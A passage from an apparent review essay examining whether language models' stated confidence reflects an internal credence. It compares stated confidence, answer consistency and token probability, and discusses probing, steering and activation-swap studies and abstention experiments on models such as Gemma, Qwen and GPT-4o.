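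Most of the improvement in AUROC came with the instruction to give only a short guess. This is probably because chat models tend to answer in a full sentence without that instruction, so "Fincher" has a low probability as the first word no matter how confident the model is about the director.

The choice of answer string also affects the results. When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the average score after the original prompt fell from 0.73 to 0.27, while its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The higher AUROC doesn't show better self-knowledge, because the reference answer tends to be probable when the model's own answer matches it, so scoring it in effect uses the answer key. Scoring only the answer's first token instead of all its tokens had a smaller effect, changing the gap in ECE between the two measures by 0.05 to 0.06.

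Stated confidence also depended on how the answer was written. Kim and Kang inserted answers of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, two correct forms of the same answer received confidences that differed by 11 points on average. Replacing the right answer with another model's plausible wrong answer lowered confidence by only 6 points. A credence that Fincher directed the film shouldn't depend on how someone spells his name, so neither measure can reflect that credence alone.

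The experiments used short factual questions and mostly models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

### Comparisons with accuracy

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested stated confidence and answer frequency on the same models using SimpleQA, their new set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked OpenAI models for a best guess with a percentage, and separately asked each question 100 times at temperature 1. Every model's stated confidence was too high. For the reasoning model o1-preview, however, the frequency of the most common answer roughly equaled its accuracy, so its stated confidence must have been higher than its answer frequency on average. They grouped answers by matching strings, so varied wording may have lowered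 some of the frequencies.

Later tests of stated confidence found similar overconfidence, with exceptions. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) repeated that part of the SimpleQA test with questions about software development. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but all the models were overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models as agents under two conditions. In the easier one, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 such answers, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 95% were right. In the harder condition, where the evidence was buried, Fable 5's average confidence was 93.5% and 89% were right. On *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score of any model, 0.103, and a human tester scored 0.105.

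Three other papers compared how well the measures separate right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* sampled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 16 times on each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on several datasets, including TriviaQA. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 TriviaQA questions to models from two families. The table shows their results as AUROC.

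| Source | Stated confidence | Answer consistency | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation*, SimpleQA | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.596 (P(True)) |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 (answer tokens) |
| Meyer and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.956 and 0.937 | 0.765 and 0.790 | – |

Consistency separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in two of the papers, and clearly worse in the third. Part of the reason for the third paper's result is that Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with only three others, so agreement could take just four values. Their models also made only nine and eight errors, which makes the AUROC imprecise. But all three other samples agreed with four of the nine errors and two of the eight, and more samples wouldn't necessarily fix that. In the Qwen model, by contrast, nearly all the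 stated confidences were close to 100%, so they were of little use for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Average stated confidence and average consistency also differ. On TriviaQA, Hobelsberger and colleagues found averages of 68% for stated confidence and 38% for consistency, while accuracy was about 50%. If both are read as probabilities of being right, stated confidence was too high and consistency too low. The 38% partly reflects the scoring method, because they measured consistency as the average similarity between pairs of answers, which isn't quite the same as the share of identical answers.

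### Scores for matching words to answer frequency

Other researchers compare expressed confidence with consistency directly, without asking whether the answers are right. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores each claim in a reply for how decisively the model worded it, from 0 to 1, and for the model's *intrinsic confidence* in it. The faithfulness of a reply with $N$ claims is then

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

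The Fight Club reply scores 0.65 if we treat the stated 95% as decisiveness and the 60 in 100 as intrinsic confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which measures intrinsic confidence by whether repeated samples conflict, reports that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models and found that training them to reason did not by itself improve the match between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence.

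These scores are hard to interpret. According to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that is always fully decisive, because the benchmark weights every level of intrinsic confidence equally, which makes the average gap between decisiveness and confidence 0.5. But a model that worded everything with a decisiveness of 0.5 would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, beating the leading models even though its wording would be just as uninformative.

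Calling answer frequency "intrinsic confidence" also assumes that it is the model's confidence, which needs to be shown. Without that assumption, a low score shows only that the model's wording and answer frequency differ, not that the wording misreports the model's confidence.

### Which measures are coherent?

Credences in incompatible answers should total at most 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* collected the different answers that the Qwen model gave to each SimpleQA question and added up its stated confidence in them. These totals differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, so they came to about 6. The model could give half a dozen different answers to one question and state near-certainty in each. For P(True), the average difference was 4.13. Answer consistency always totals 1 because it measures each answer's share of the samples.

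Another test appears to favour stated confidence. The paper used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" Anyone who can answer that can also answer "Where was David Fincher born?", so confidence in the easier question should be at least as high. Consistency was higher for the harder question in 31% of cases, while stated confidence was higher in only 4.9%. Chance probably accounts for part of the 31%, because a share estimated from 16 samples can easily be 10 points off. The 4.9% is weak evidence for stated confidence, because a model that states nearly 100% every time will rarely state more for the harder question.

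So neither measure gives a coherent set of credences when taken at face value. The Qwen model might have coherent credences that both measures distort, or it might have none.

### Can a model describe its own answers?

If a model had access to its own range of answers, it might be able to report that range without sampling. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested this with a score called SelfReflect. They drew 50 answers to a question and had the model write a summary of its possible answers. A second model then guessed a hidden word in a new answer, once given the summary and once given the 50 answers. The score is lower when the two sets of guesses are closer, which indicates a better summary.

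Gemma 3 27B was scored on how faithfully it summarised its own possible answers to questions from three datasets, with lower scores being better. Its single greedy answer, used as the summary, scored 0.100. Its summaries scored 0.113 when the prompt asked for all the possibilities, 0.120 when it reasoned about them first, and 0.096 when it was given 20 of its own sampled answers to summarise. Most of the other models, including reasoning models, showed the same pattern. They could summarise their answers faithfully only when they were given a set of them.

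The greedy answer is a strong baseline here because Gemma gave the same answer every time on 71% of the questions. Reasoning often introduced alternatives the model would never have given. On 36% of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's samples all agreed, but its reasoned summary listed several answers. Asking for "all possibilities" may also lead a model to describe what could be true rather than what it would write, so the test may understate what models can report about themselves.

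In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with ethical dilemmas. They had models reason about each dilemma ten times and recorded how the choices split. They then asked the models to predict, without reasoning, what they would choose. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. On average across several tasks, models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

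In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, models had little knowledge of how their own rates of answering yes differed from those of a typical model. Because rates are similar across models, a model can partly predict its own from general knowledge of how language models behave, but it can't predict the difference that way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but doesn't treat this as proof that they are aware of their own processing. Predicting a choice in a dilemma also differs from knowing how likely an answer is to be true. For example, a model could be quite sure that it will write "Fincher" but have no credence about who directed the film.

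### What disagreement proves

Suppose the Fight Club model states 95% confidence, names Fincher in 60% of samples and has a P(True) of 0.80. If it has one fixed credence, at most one of these numbers can equal it, and possibly none does. We can't tell from the numbers alone which to reject, and we have no reason to expect the credence to fall in the middle of them.

The measure that best matches accuracy may not be the one that best reflects the model's credence. If the model gets 60% of such questions right, answer frequency is the best calibrated of the three measures and the most useful for deciding which answers to check. But the stated number could still accurately report a credence that is too high. Even if all three measures agreed, that wouldn't show that the model has a credence about who directed the film. They could all be 0.95 because the training text so often names Fincher alongside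 the film.

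## Is the stated number read from an internal confidence state?

Researchers can compare a model's outputs with each other. They can also examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, and change them to see how this affects the stated confidence.

This kind of work bears on whether some internal state causes the stated number and, separately, on whether that state is a credence. For example, a state that registers only how obscure a film is could cause the model to state lower confidence for more obscure films, but it wouldn't be a degree of belief about who directed them.

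### Reading and changing activations

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from many questions, along with the quantity they want to predict, such as the confidence the model stated. They then look for weights that turn each activation into a good prediction:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token and one layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. If the predictions are accurate on new questions, the activation contains information about the quantity, though the network may not use it.

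Researchers use steering to test whether the stated number depends on an internal confidence state. They average the model's activations over high-confidence cases and subtract the average over low-confidence cases to get a direction $v$. When the model processes a new question, they add a multiple of $v$ to its activation $h$, which becomes $h + \alpha v$. If the stated confidence rises when $\alpha$ is positive and falls when it is negative, then moving the activation along $v$ affects the stated confidence.

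In a *swap*, researchers copy a whole activation from the model's run on one question into its run on another. Suppose a model is almost certain that Fincher directed Fight Club but doubtful about who wrote an obscure opera. If copying an activation from the opera question lowers its stated confidence in Fincher, something in that activation affects the stated confidence, because the question and answer about Fincher haven't changed.

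### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues used these methods to find out when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. The model might do so only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, and retrieve the result when asked.

Their prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten ratings, and finally the word "Confidence" with a colon. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activation at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instructions. A confidence signal at the line break must therefore form before the model has read any request for a rating. (The prompt's first sentence does mention an answer the model gave before, which might lead it to anticipate such a request.)

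For steering, they derived a direction by comparing 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, where the model produces the rating, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, whose activation determines the answer's first token.

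They then replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which made Gemma give its lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none. The line break's activation therefore carries some of the relevant information but doesn't account for most of the effect.

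The swap used 400 questions with high ratings and 400 with low ones (the low group included repeats). Copying an activation from a low-rated answer to the line break after a high-rated one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. The effect was strongest at layer 26. Because any activation from another answer might disrupt the model, swaps between answers with similar ratings served as a control, and they had much less effect.

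The last step was to trace the route the information takes. Tokens receive information from earlier tokens through attention, which researchers can block between chosen tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Blocking every later token's attention to the line break still changed 20% of the ratings.

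### More than token probability

A simpler explanation, that Gemma just reports how probable the tokens of its answer were, accounts for only part of the variation in its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the tokens' log-probabilities with six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained another 38%.

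They interpret the extra 38% as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That may be right, but explaining more of the ratings doesn't show that the ratings are more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71. Some of the extra information could affect how sure the model sounds without affecting whether it is right.

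The 38% figure is also for layer 40, whereas interventions at the line break worked best around layer 25. A probe at layer 40 could be reading information that no longer influences the rating. The same experiments showed this clearly at the token after the line break, where probes could read confidence but steering and swaps had no effect.

The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for a prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 100. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, swapping and restoring activations at the line break also worked, but wiping the information there had no effect. Probes found confidence information throughout the reasoning trace, with more towards the end, so the final token could probably get it from elsewhere.

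### How far this fills the gap

Keeling and Street objected that nobody had described a mechanism by which a model's credence would influence its reports. Kumaran and colleagues describe such a mechanism for an internal signal that may or may not be a credence. The signal forms after the answer, travels to the point where the model states its confidence, and changes the scores of the possible ratings before any sampling.

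Their results come from greedy decoding, but they also measured how the interventions changed the scores, which determine the probabilities of sampled replies. In the Fight Club example, suppose a swapped activation raises the score of "80%" from 0 to 1.61 and lowers that of "95%" from 1.61 to 0. The probability of "80%" then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, that of "95%" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average reply drops from 93.3 to 87.3. A single reply might still be "95%", but the distribution of replies depends on the internal state, which is necessary for replies to be evidence of that state.

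The mechanism doesn't provide the guarantee that Keeling and Street asked for at one point. The stated number also depends on other factors, such as whether the answer appears in the model's own message or the user's. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test small rewordings or instructions to answer "confidently", so we don't know whether those change the internal state or only how the model reports it.

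It is also uncertain what the state represents. A swap transfers everything in the activation, so the swaps do not rule out content features that merely correlate with confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues argue that they do. If low-rated answers tend to be about obscure subjects, the copied activation may encode that the subject is obscure, which later layers turn into a low rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings control for the disruption that any swap causes, but not for content that differs systematically between high-rated and low-rated answers.

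In these models, an internal state helps cause the stated confidence. The evidence is strong because several different interventions give consistent results and the neighbouring token is a good control. It is still unclear whether this state is a credence.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports less favourable results. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the open-weight Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Their detailed figures are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no chat training.

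The model attempted each question 50 times, and a probe was trained to predict how often it was right from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new questions, the probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state when asked only to rate its chances of being right, and explained 85% of the variance in that confidence.

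If the model based its stated confidence on the same information that predicts its accuracy, the two probes might have similar weights. The usual measure of similarity is the *cosine* of the angle between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033 about 95% of the time, so the weights were hardly more similar than expected by chance.

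Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed for a faithful report but doesn't use it. We need to know what the cosine can show before accepting this conclusion.

### What orthogonal weights prove

Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still measure the same thing. Suppose an activation has just two entries, each a slightly noisy copy of the same quantity, so that they correlate at 0.9. One probe reads only the first entry, with weights (1, 0), and the other only the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine is zero, yet their readings correlate at 0.9. In general, the correlation between two readings is

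$$\text{corr} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of weights and $\Sigma$ records how the entries of the activations vary together. The cosine leaves out $\Sigma$, so it can't show whether the readings are related.

The two probes also used activations from different prompts, one telling the model to solve the problem and the other telling it to rate its confidence without solving it. A network might represent the same quantity in different directions under the two prompts.

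Miao and Ungar's further checks on matched activations largely resolve the first worry. They found ten directions each for accuracy and confidence, then looked for the combinations, one from each set, that were most strongly related. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. In the two-entry example it would be 0.9. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%.

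These results are good evidence that the confidence the base Qwen model states before answering depends little on the information that best predicts its accuracy. They don't show complete independence, since a correlation of 0.40 isn't negligible.

These results also don't show that the stated confidence fails to report a credence. The accuracy probe learned to predict how often the model is right. If the model faithfully reported a mistaken credence, its stated confidence would also differ from its accuracy. The conclusion that "the model knows but doesn't say" follows only if the accuracy direction represents the model's own estimate of its chance of being right.

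### Rating and solving together

Miao and Ungar also compared asking the model only to rate its confidence with asking it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. In each case, they took the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and likewise for high and low accuracy.

When the model only gave a rating, the two directions were weakly aligned in the later layers, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this *reasoning contamination* and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence.

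The two extremes come from different layers, +0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15, so they don't show a drop of 0.89 at any one layer. In the joint condition, though, the directions opposed each other throughout.

The name is also misleading, because the model had not yet done any reasoning when the activations were recorded. They came from the last token of the prompt, and the joint prompt told the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem. The prompts differed in the instruction to solve the problem afterwards, so the experiment shows an effect of that instruction rather than of having reasoned. It can't explain why confidence stated after a long reasoning trace is sometimes too high.

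Differences between averages also reflect anything else that separates the groups. If long problems lowered accuracy but raised stated confidence, problem length alone could make the two directions oppose each other.

### Steering the number towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar showed that steering a model along the confidence direction changes the confidence it states. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, steering moved the average from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. The average for Qwen2.5-7B moved less, from 61% down to 46% or up to 68%.

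They built this direction from 11 versions of the rating prompt, most with an added note, such as a statement that the model was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities or an instruction to trust its reasoning. Comparing prompt versions on the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but the direction may then represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure. Kumaran and colleagues compared different answers under one prompt, which is closer to what a search for a credence requires.

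Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model would solve a problem, and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They computed each final figure from the average of 50 sampled ratings per question.

This shows that the activations contain information that would improve the stated number. But the researchers connected that information to the number themselves, by training a probe on known results and choosing how strongly to steer, so the finding isn't evidence that the model makes that connection on its own.

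### Circuits that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that some model components push the stated number up whether or not the answer is right. The study used the 3-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took confident wrong answers, replaced each with the correct answer, and selected the cases in which this sharply *lowered* the model's preference for high numbers.

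They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. A check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results.

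Steering these components reduced overconfidence. On PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020 for the Llama model. Such a fall doesn't require better self-knowledge, because an ordinary statistical correction fitted to half of the Llama model's ratings achieved an ECE of 0.008 on the other half.

The most informative control replaced the model's wrong answers with other wrong answers. For example, the model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, but he was a politician. The table shows the change in the preference for high numbers, averaged across questions, in units of token score.

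| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Another form of the true answer | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. This is a serious problem for using stated confidence to detect errors, but it is weaker evidence against there being a credence behind the number. A confident false belief would also produce uniformly low ratings for everything except the model's own answer. Someone who firmly but wrongly believes that Feilden was an architect should have low confidence in "politician", "priest" and "board game" alike.

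The control was also limited to questions on which the true answer had lowered the model's confidence. When Zhao and colleagues analysed questions on which the true answer had raised it, they found a circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first. The control therefore describes one part of how these models produce confidence, not their response to truth in general.

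### A probe with better calibration

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the news-forecasting model, to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. They then compared the best-calibrated type of probe with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts:

| Measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.093 |
| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |

The probe and the model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, but the probe's numbers were closer to the real success rates. When the model stated 93% on average, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44%.

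Sarfati and colleagues describe this as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. The equal AUROCs suggest a more modest interpretation. Unlike the model's stated number, the probe was fitted to thousands of outcomes, so it could learn which readings went with a 70% success rate. A correction fitted to the stated numbers could learn the same thing. In a test on mathematics problems, after training that rewarded calibration, stated confidence with such a correction had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking those answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

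Probes had a clearer advantage over stated confidence in two general-purpose models. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102, against 0.691 and 0.255 for stated confidence. Its AUROC advantage remained after the researchers removed traces in which the model had already written a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated (an ECE of 0.054 against 0.287), but its AUROC advantage was uncertain once they removed traces that gave away the answer.

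None of these comparisons tests whether the state the probe reads causes the stated number. Sarfati and colleagues came closer by removing news articles from the prompt or adding misleading ones. Changes in a probe's reading correlated at 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. But the edited prompt could have affected the internal state and the stated probability separately. Showing that the state causes the number would require changing the activations while keeping the prompt the same.

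### Information the model may not use

A probe trained on outcomes learns from the answer key which of the model's internal patterns go with success. The model may never use those patterns to judge its own answers, just as a patient may not know about a fracture that a trained radiologist can see on an X-ray.

In the forecasting study, for example, the model was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt contained the answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. A probe could score well by detecting whether the articles contained a clear answer, which is useful information about the forecast but different from a degree of belief that the forecast is true.

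Some probes may predict well without using anything the network has computed. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually became informative within the first 5% of the layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, a simple classifier that used only the words in the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth. Probes in later layers generally did better, so this concern applies to early signals and not to all probes.

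*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that trace length, answer form and problem difficulty also predict correctness, so a probe may score well by picking up any of these. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty. With that control, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they could still help to separate two answers to the same question. The second result matters more in looking for a credence, because the question's difficulty can't explain it.

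A network's output may not reflect what the network has computed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a very small model answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a balanced test of validity, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, yet a probe separated the valid items from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly found that activations reflected corrupted steps in a calculation, while stated confidence was a crude check on whether the output looked plausible.

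Probes trained to detect whether an answer is correct also seem to partly detect whether the model is sticking to it. In *Not One Belief* (2026), models sometimes kept a wrong answer after a further message from the user, and the probe's reading then rose in all 24 sets of tests. The answer was still wrong, so the reading shouldn't have risen if it reflected only correctness.

### Do the studies conflict?

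The main studies differ in their models, in when the model gave its rating, and in which activations the researchers used.

| Study | Main models | Time of rating | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | After the answer | Line break after the answer |
| Miao and Ungar | Base models with 7–8 billion parameters | Before any answer | Last token of the prompt |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat models with 3 billion parameters | After the answer | Last token before the number |
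| Sarfati and colleagues | A forecaster with 8 billion parameters | After reasoning and the answer | Prompt and reasoning combined |

When the model rates its confidence probably matters most. Confidence in a finished answer differs from confidence before answering, and it could have a separate internal state that doesn't exist at the end of the prompt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. At most layers, probes that read activations after the solution were better calibrated than probes that read them before it.

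Information about correctness can be available early. In the forecasting model, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. Much of the evidence for a forecast is in the articles, so the model may need little reasoning to reach an answer. A mathematics problem can be different, because the model may have to try a method before it can predict which one will work.

Kumaran and colleagues found their signal in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Miao and Ungar found nearly orthogonal directions in the base version of the same model, so size alone does not explain the difference. Chat training or the timing of the rating could account for it, and no study covered here separates the two.

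These results are compatible. An internal state after the answer can cause the stated confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues found, while containing only part of the available information about accuracy. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, which is well above chance but far from perfect. Zhao and colleagues' circuit could then push the number up as the model writes it. This account fits the evidence, but it combines findings from different models, and nobody has tested the whole account in one of them.

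### Is the state a credence?

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean the same kind of state that people have, not merely something that resembles it in some ways. This is a high standard, but it doesn't require the state to be biological. *Functionalism* offers a simple way to allow for credences in software. On this view, a mental state is defined by what causes it, what other states it interacts with, and what behaviour it produces.

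The state after Gemma's answer meets part of this standard because it responds to the answer and affects the rating, but several other states could do the same. Text that follows an answer often depends on how good the answer is, so a network trained to predict text could learn to represent how likely someone is to accept or correct the answer. That state would form before anyone asked for a rating and would help produce the rating. It would be a prediction about the conversation, not necessarily a degree of belief about who directed Fight Club.

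The evidence for belief-like states in general is more direct. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied four criteria from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein: the state must distinguish truth from falsehood (*accuracy*), influence behaviour (*use*), fit with the model's other beliefs (*coherence*), and work the same way across subjects (*uniformity*). Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

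Coherence matters especially for credences, because a model's credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1. Mendozza and Søgaard looked for representations of truth, whereas Kumaran and colleagues looked for the source of a rating. If the representation of truth and the source of the rating turned out to be the same state, the case for calling that state a credence would be much stronger.

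Different forms of report should also agree if they draw on the same internal confidence state. Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break mattered for both worded ratings and numbers, but this doesn't show that the two ranked the same answers in the same way. *Measurement Validity* tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found a correlation of only 0.13 between confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 and confidence chosen from five labels. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, if these models use a single confidence state for both reports, at least one of the reports reflects very little of it.

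## Do models act on the confidence they state?

A credence should guide what someone does as well as what they say. A person who is 95% sure that David Fincher directed Fight Club should usually be willing to answer a quiz question about who directed it. A model's choices can therefore give evidence of its credence that doesn't depend on the number it writes. This is useful because repeating a question can't reveal a bias that affects every reply.

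### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0. For a model with a credence of $p$ in its answer, the expected score from answering is

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 0.75. It is 0.8 points at a credence of 0.95 and −0.6 points at a credence of 0.60. A model that states 95% and abstains, or states 60% and answers, has not acted on its stated confidence.

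One choice shows only whether the model's credence is above or below 75%, but varying the penalty narrows the range. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, the model should answer only if its credence is above $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for 9 and 95% for 19. A model that answers when the penalty is 9 but abstains when it is 19 behaves as if its credence were between 90% and 95%.

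All this assumes that the model acts to score points. A model with a strong tendency to answer might do so regardless of the penalty or its credence.

### Random reports and random choices

Sampling can make a consistent model look inconsistent. The calibrated model from the earlier example has a credence of 90% in half of its answers and 60% in the rest, and states the wrong one of the two a fifth of the time. Suppose it always answers when its credence is 90% and always abstains when it is 60%, as the scoring rule requires. A researcher who records one stated number per question will see it abstain on a fifth of the questions where it stated 90%, and answer a fifth of those where it stated 60%.

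Averaging many reports per question would solve this problem, because the averages would be 84% and 66%, which are on the correct sides of 75%. Randomness in the model's choice of whether to answer is easier to allow for than randomness in its reports, because a researcher can test whether the model answers more often as its confidence rises, without expecting a sharp switch at 75%.

A model that reasons before answering may reach a different credence when it writes a new reasoning trace. If it writes one trace before stating its confidence and another before choosing, it could report the first credence accurately, act correctly on the second, and still appear to contradict itself.

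### Does internal confidence drive abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first required GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 factual questions. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to fit the model's accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option and the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry".

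GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. This is close to the 75% in the example, but the prompt contained no scoring rule, so the figure describes how cautious GPT-4o was under that prompt.

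Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma towards low or high confidence. They built the steering direction by comparing 25 questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with 25 on which the difference was small. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

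The effect is large, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than its size suggests. The researchers built the direction partly from the probability of abstaining, so steering may have directly changed Gemma's tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. But under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when that is the most probable option, so the shift is nearly the same thing as a change in whether it abstains.

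The experiment most like the scoring example told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T = 1.8c - 97.6$$

where $c$ is its confidence in percent. With a confidence of 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. At a threshold of 75%, it needed a confidence of about 96% to answer half the time. Gemma had the opposite problem. With the same prompt it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of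 100%.

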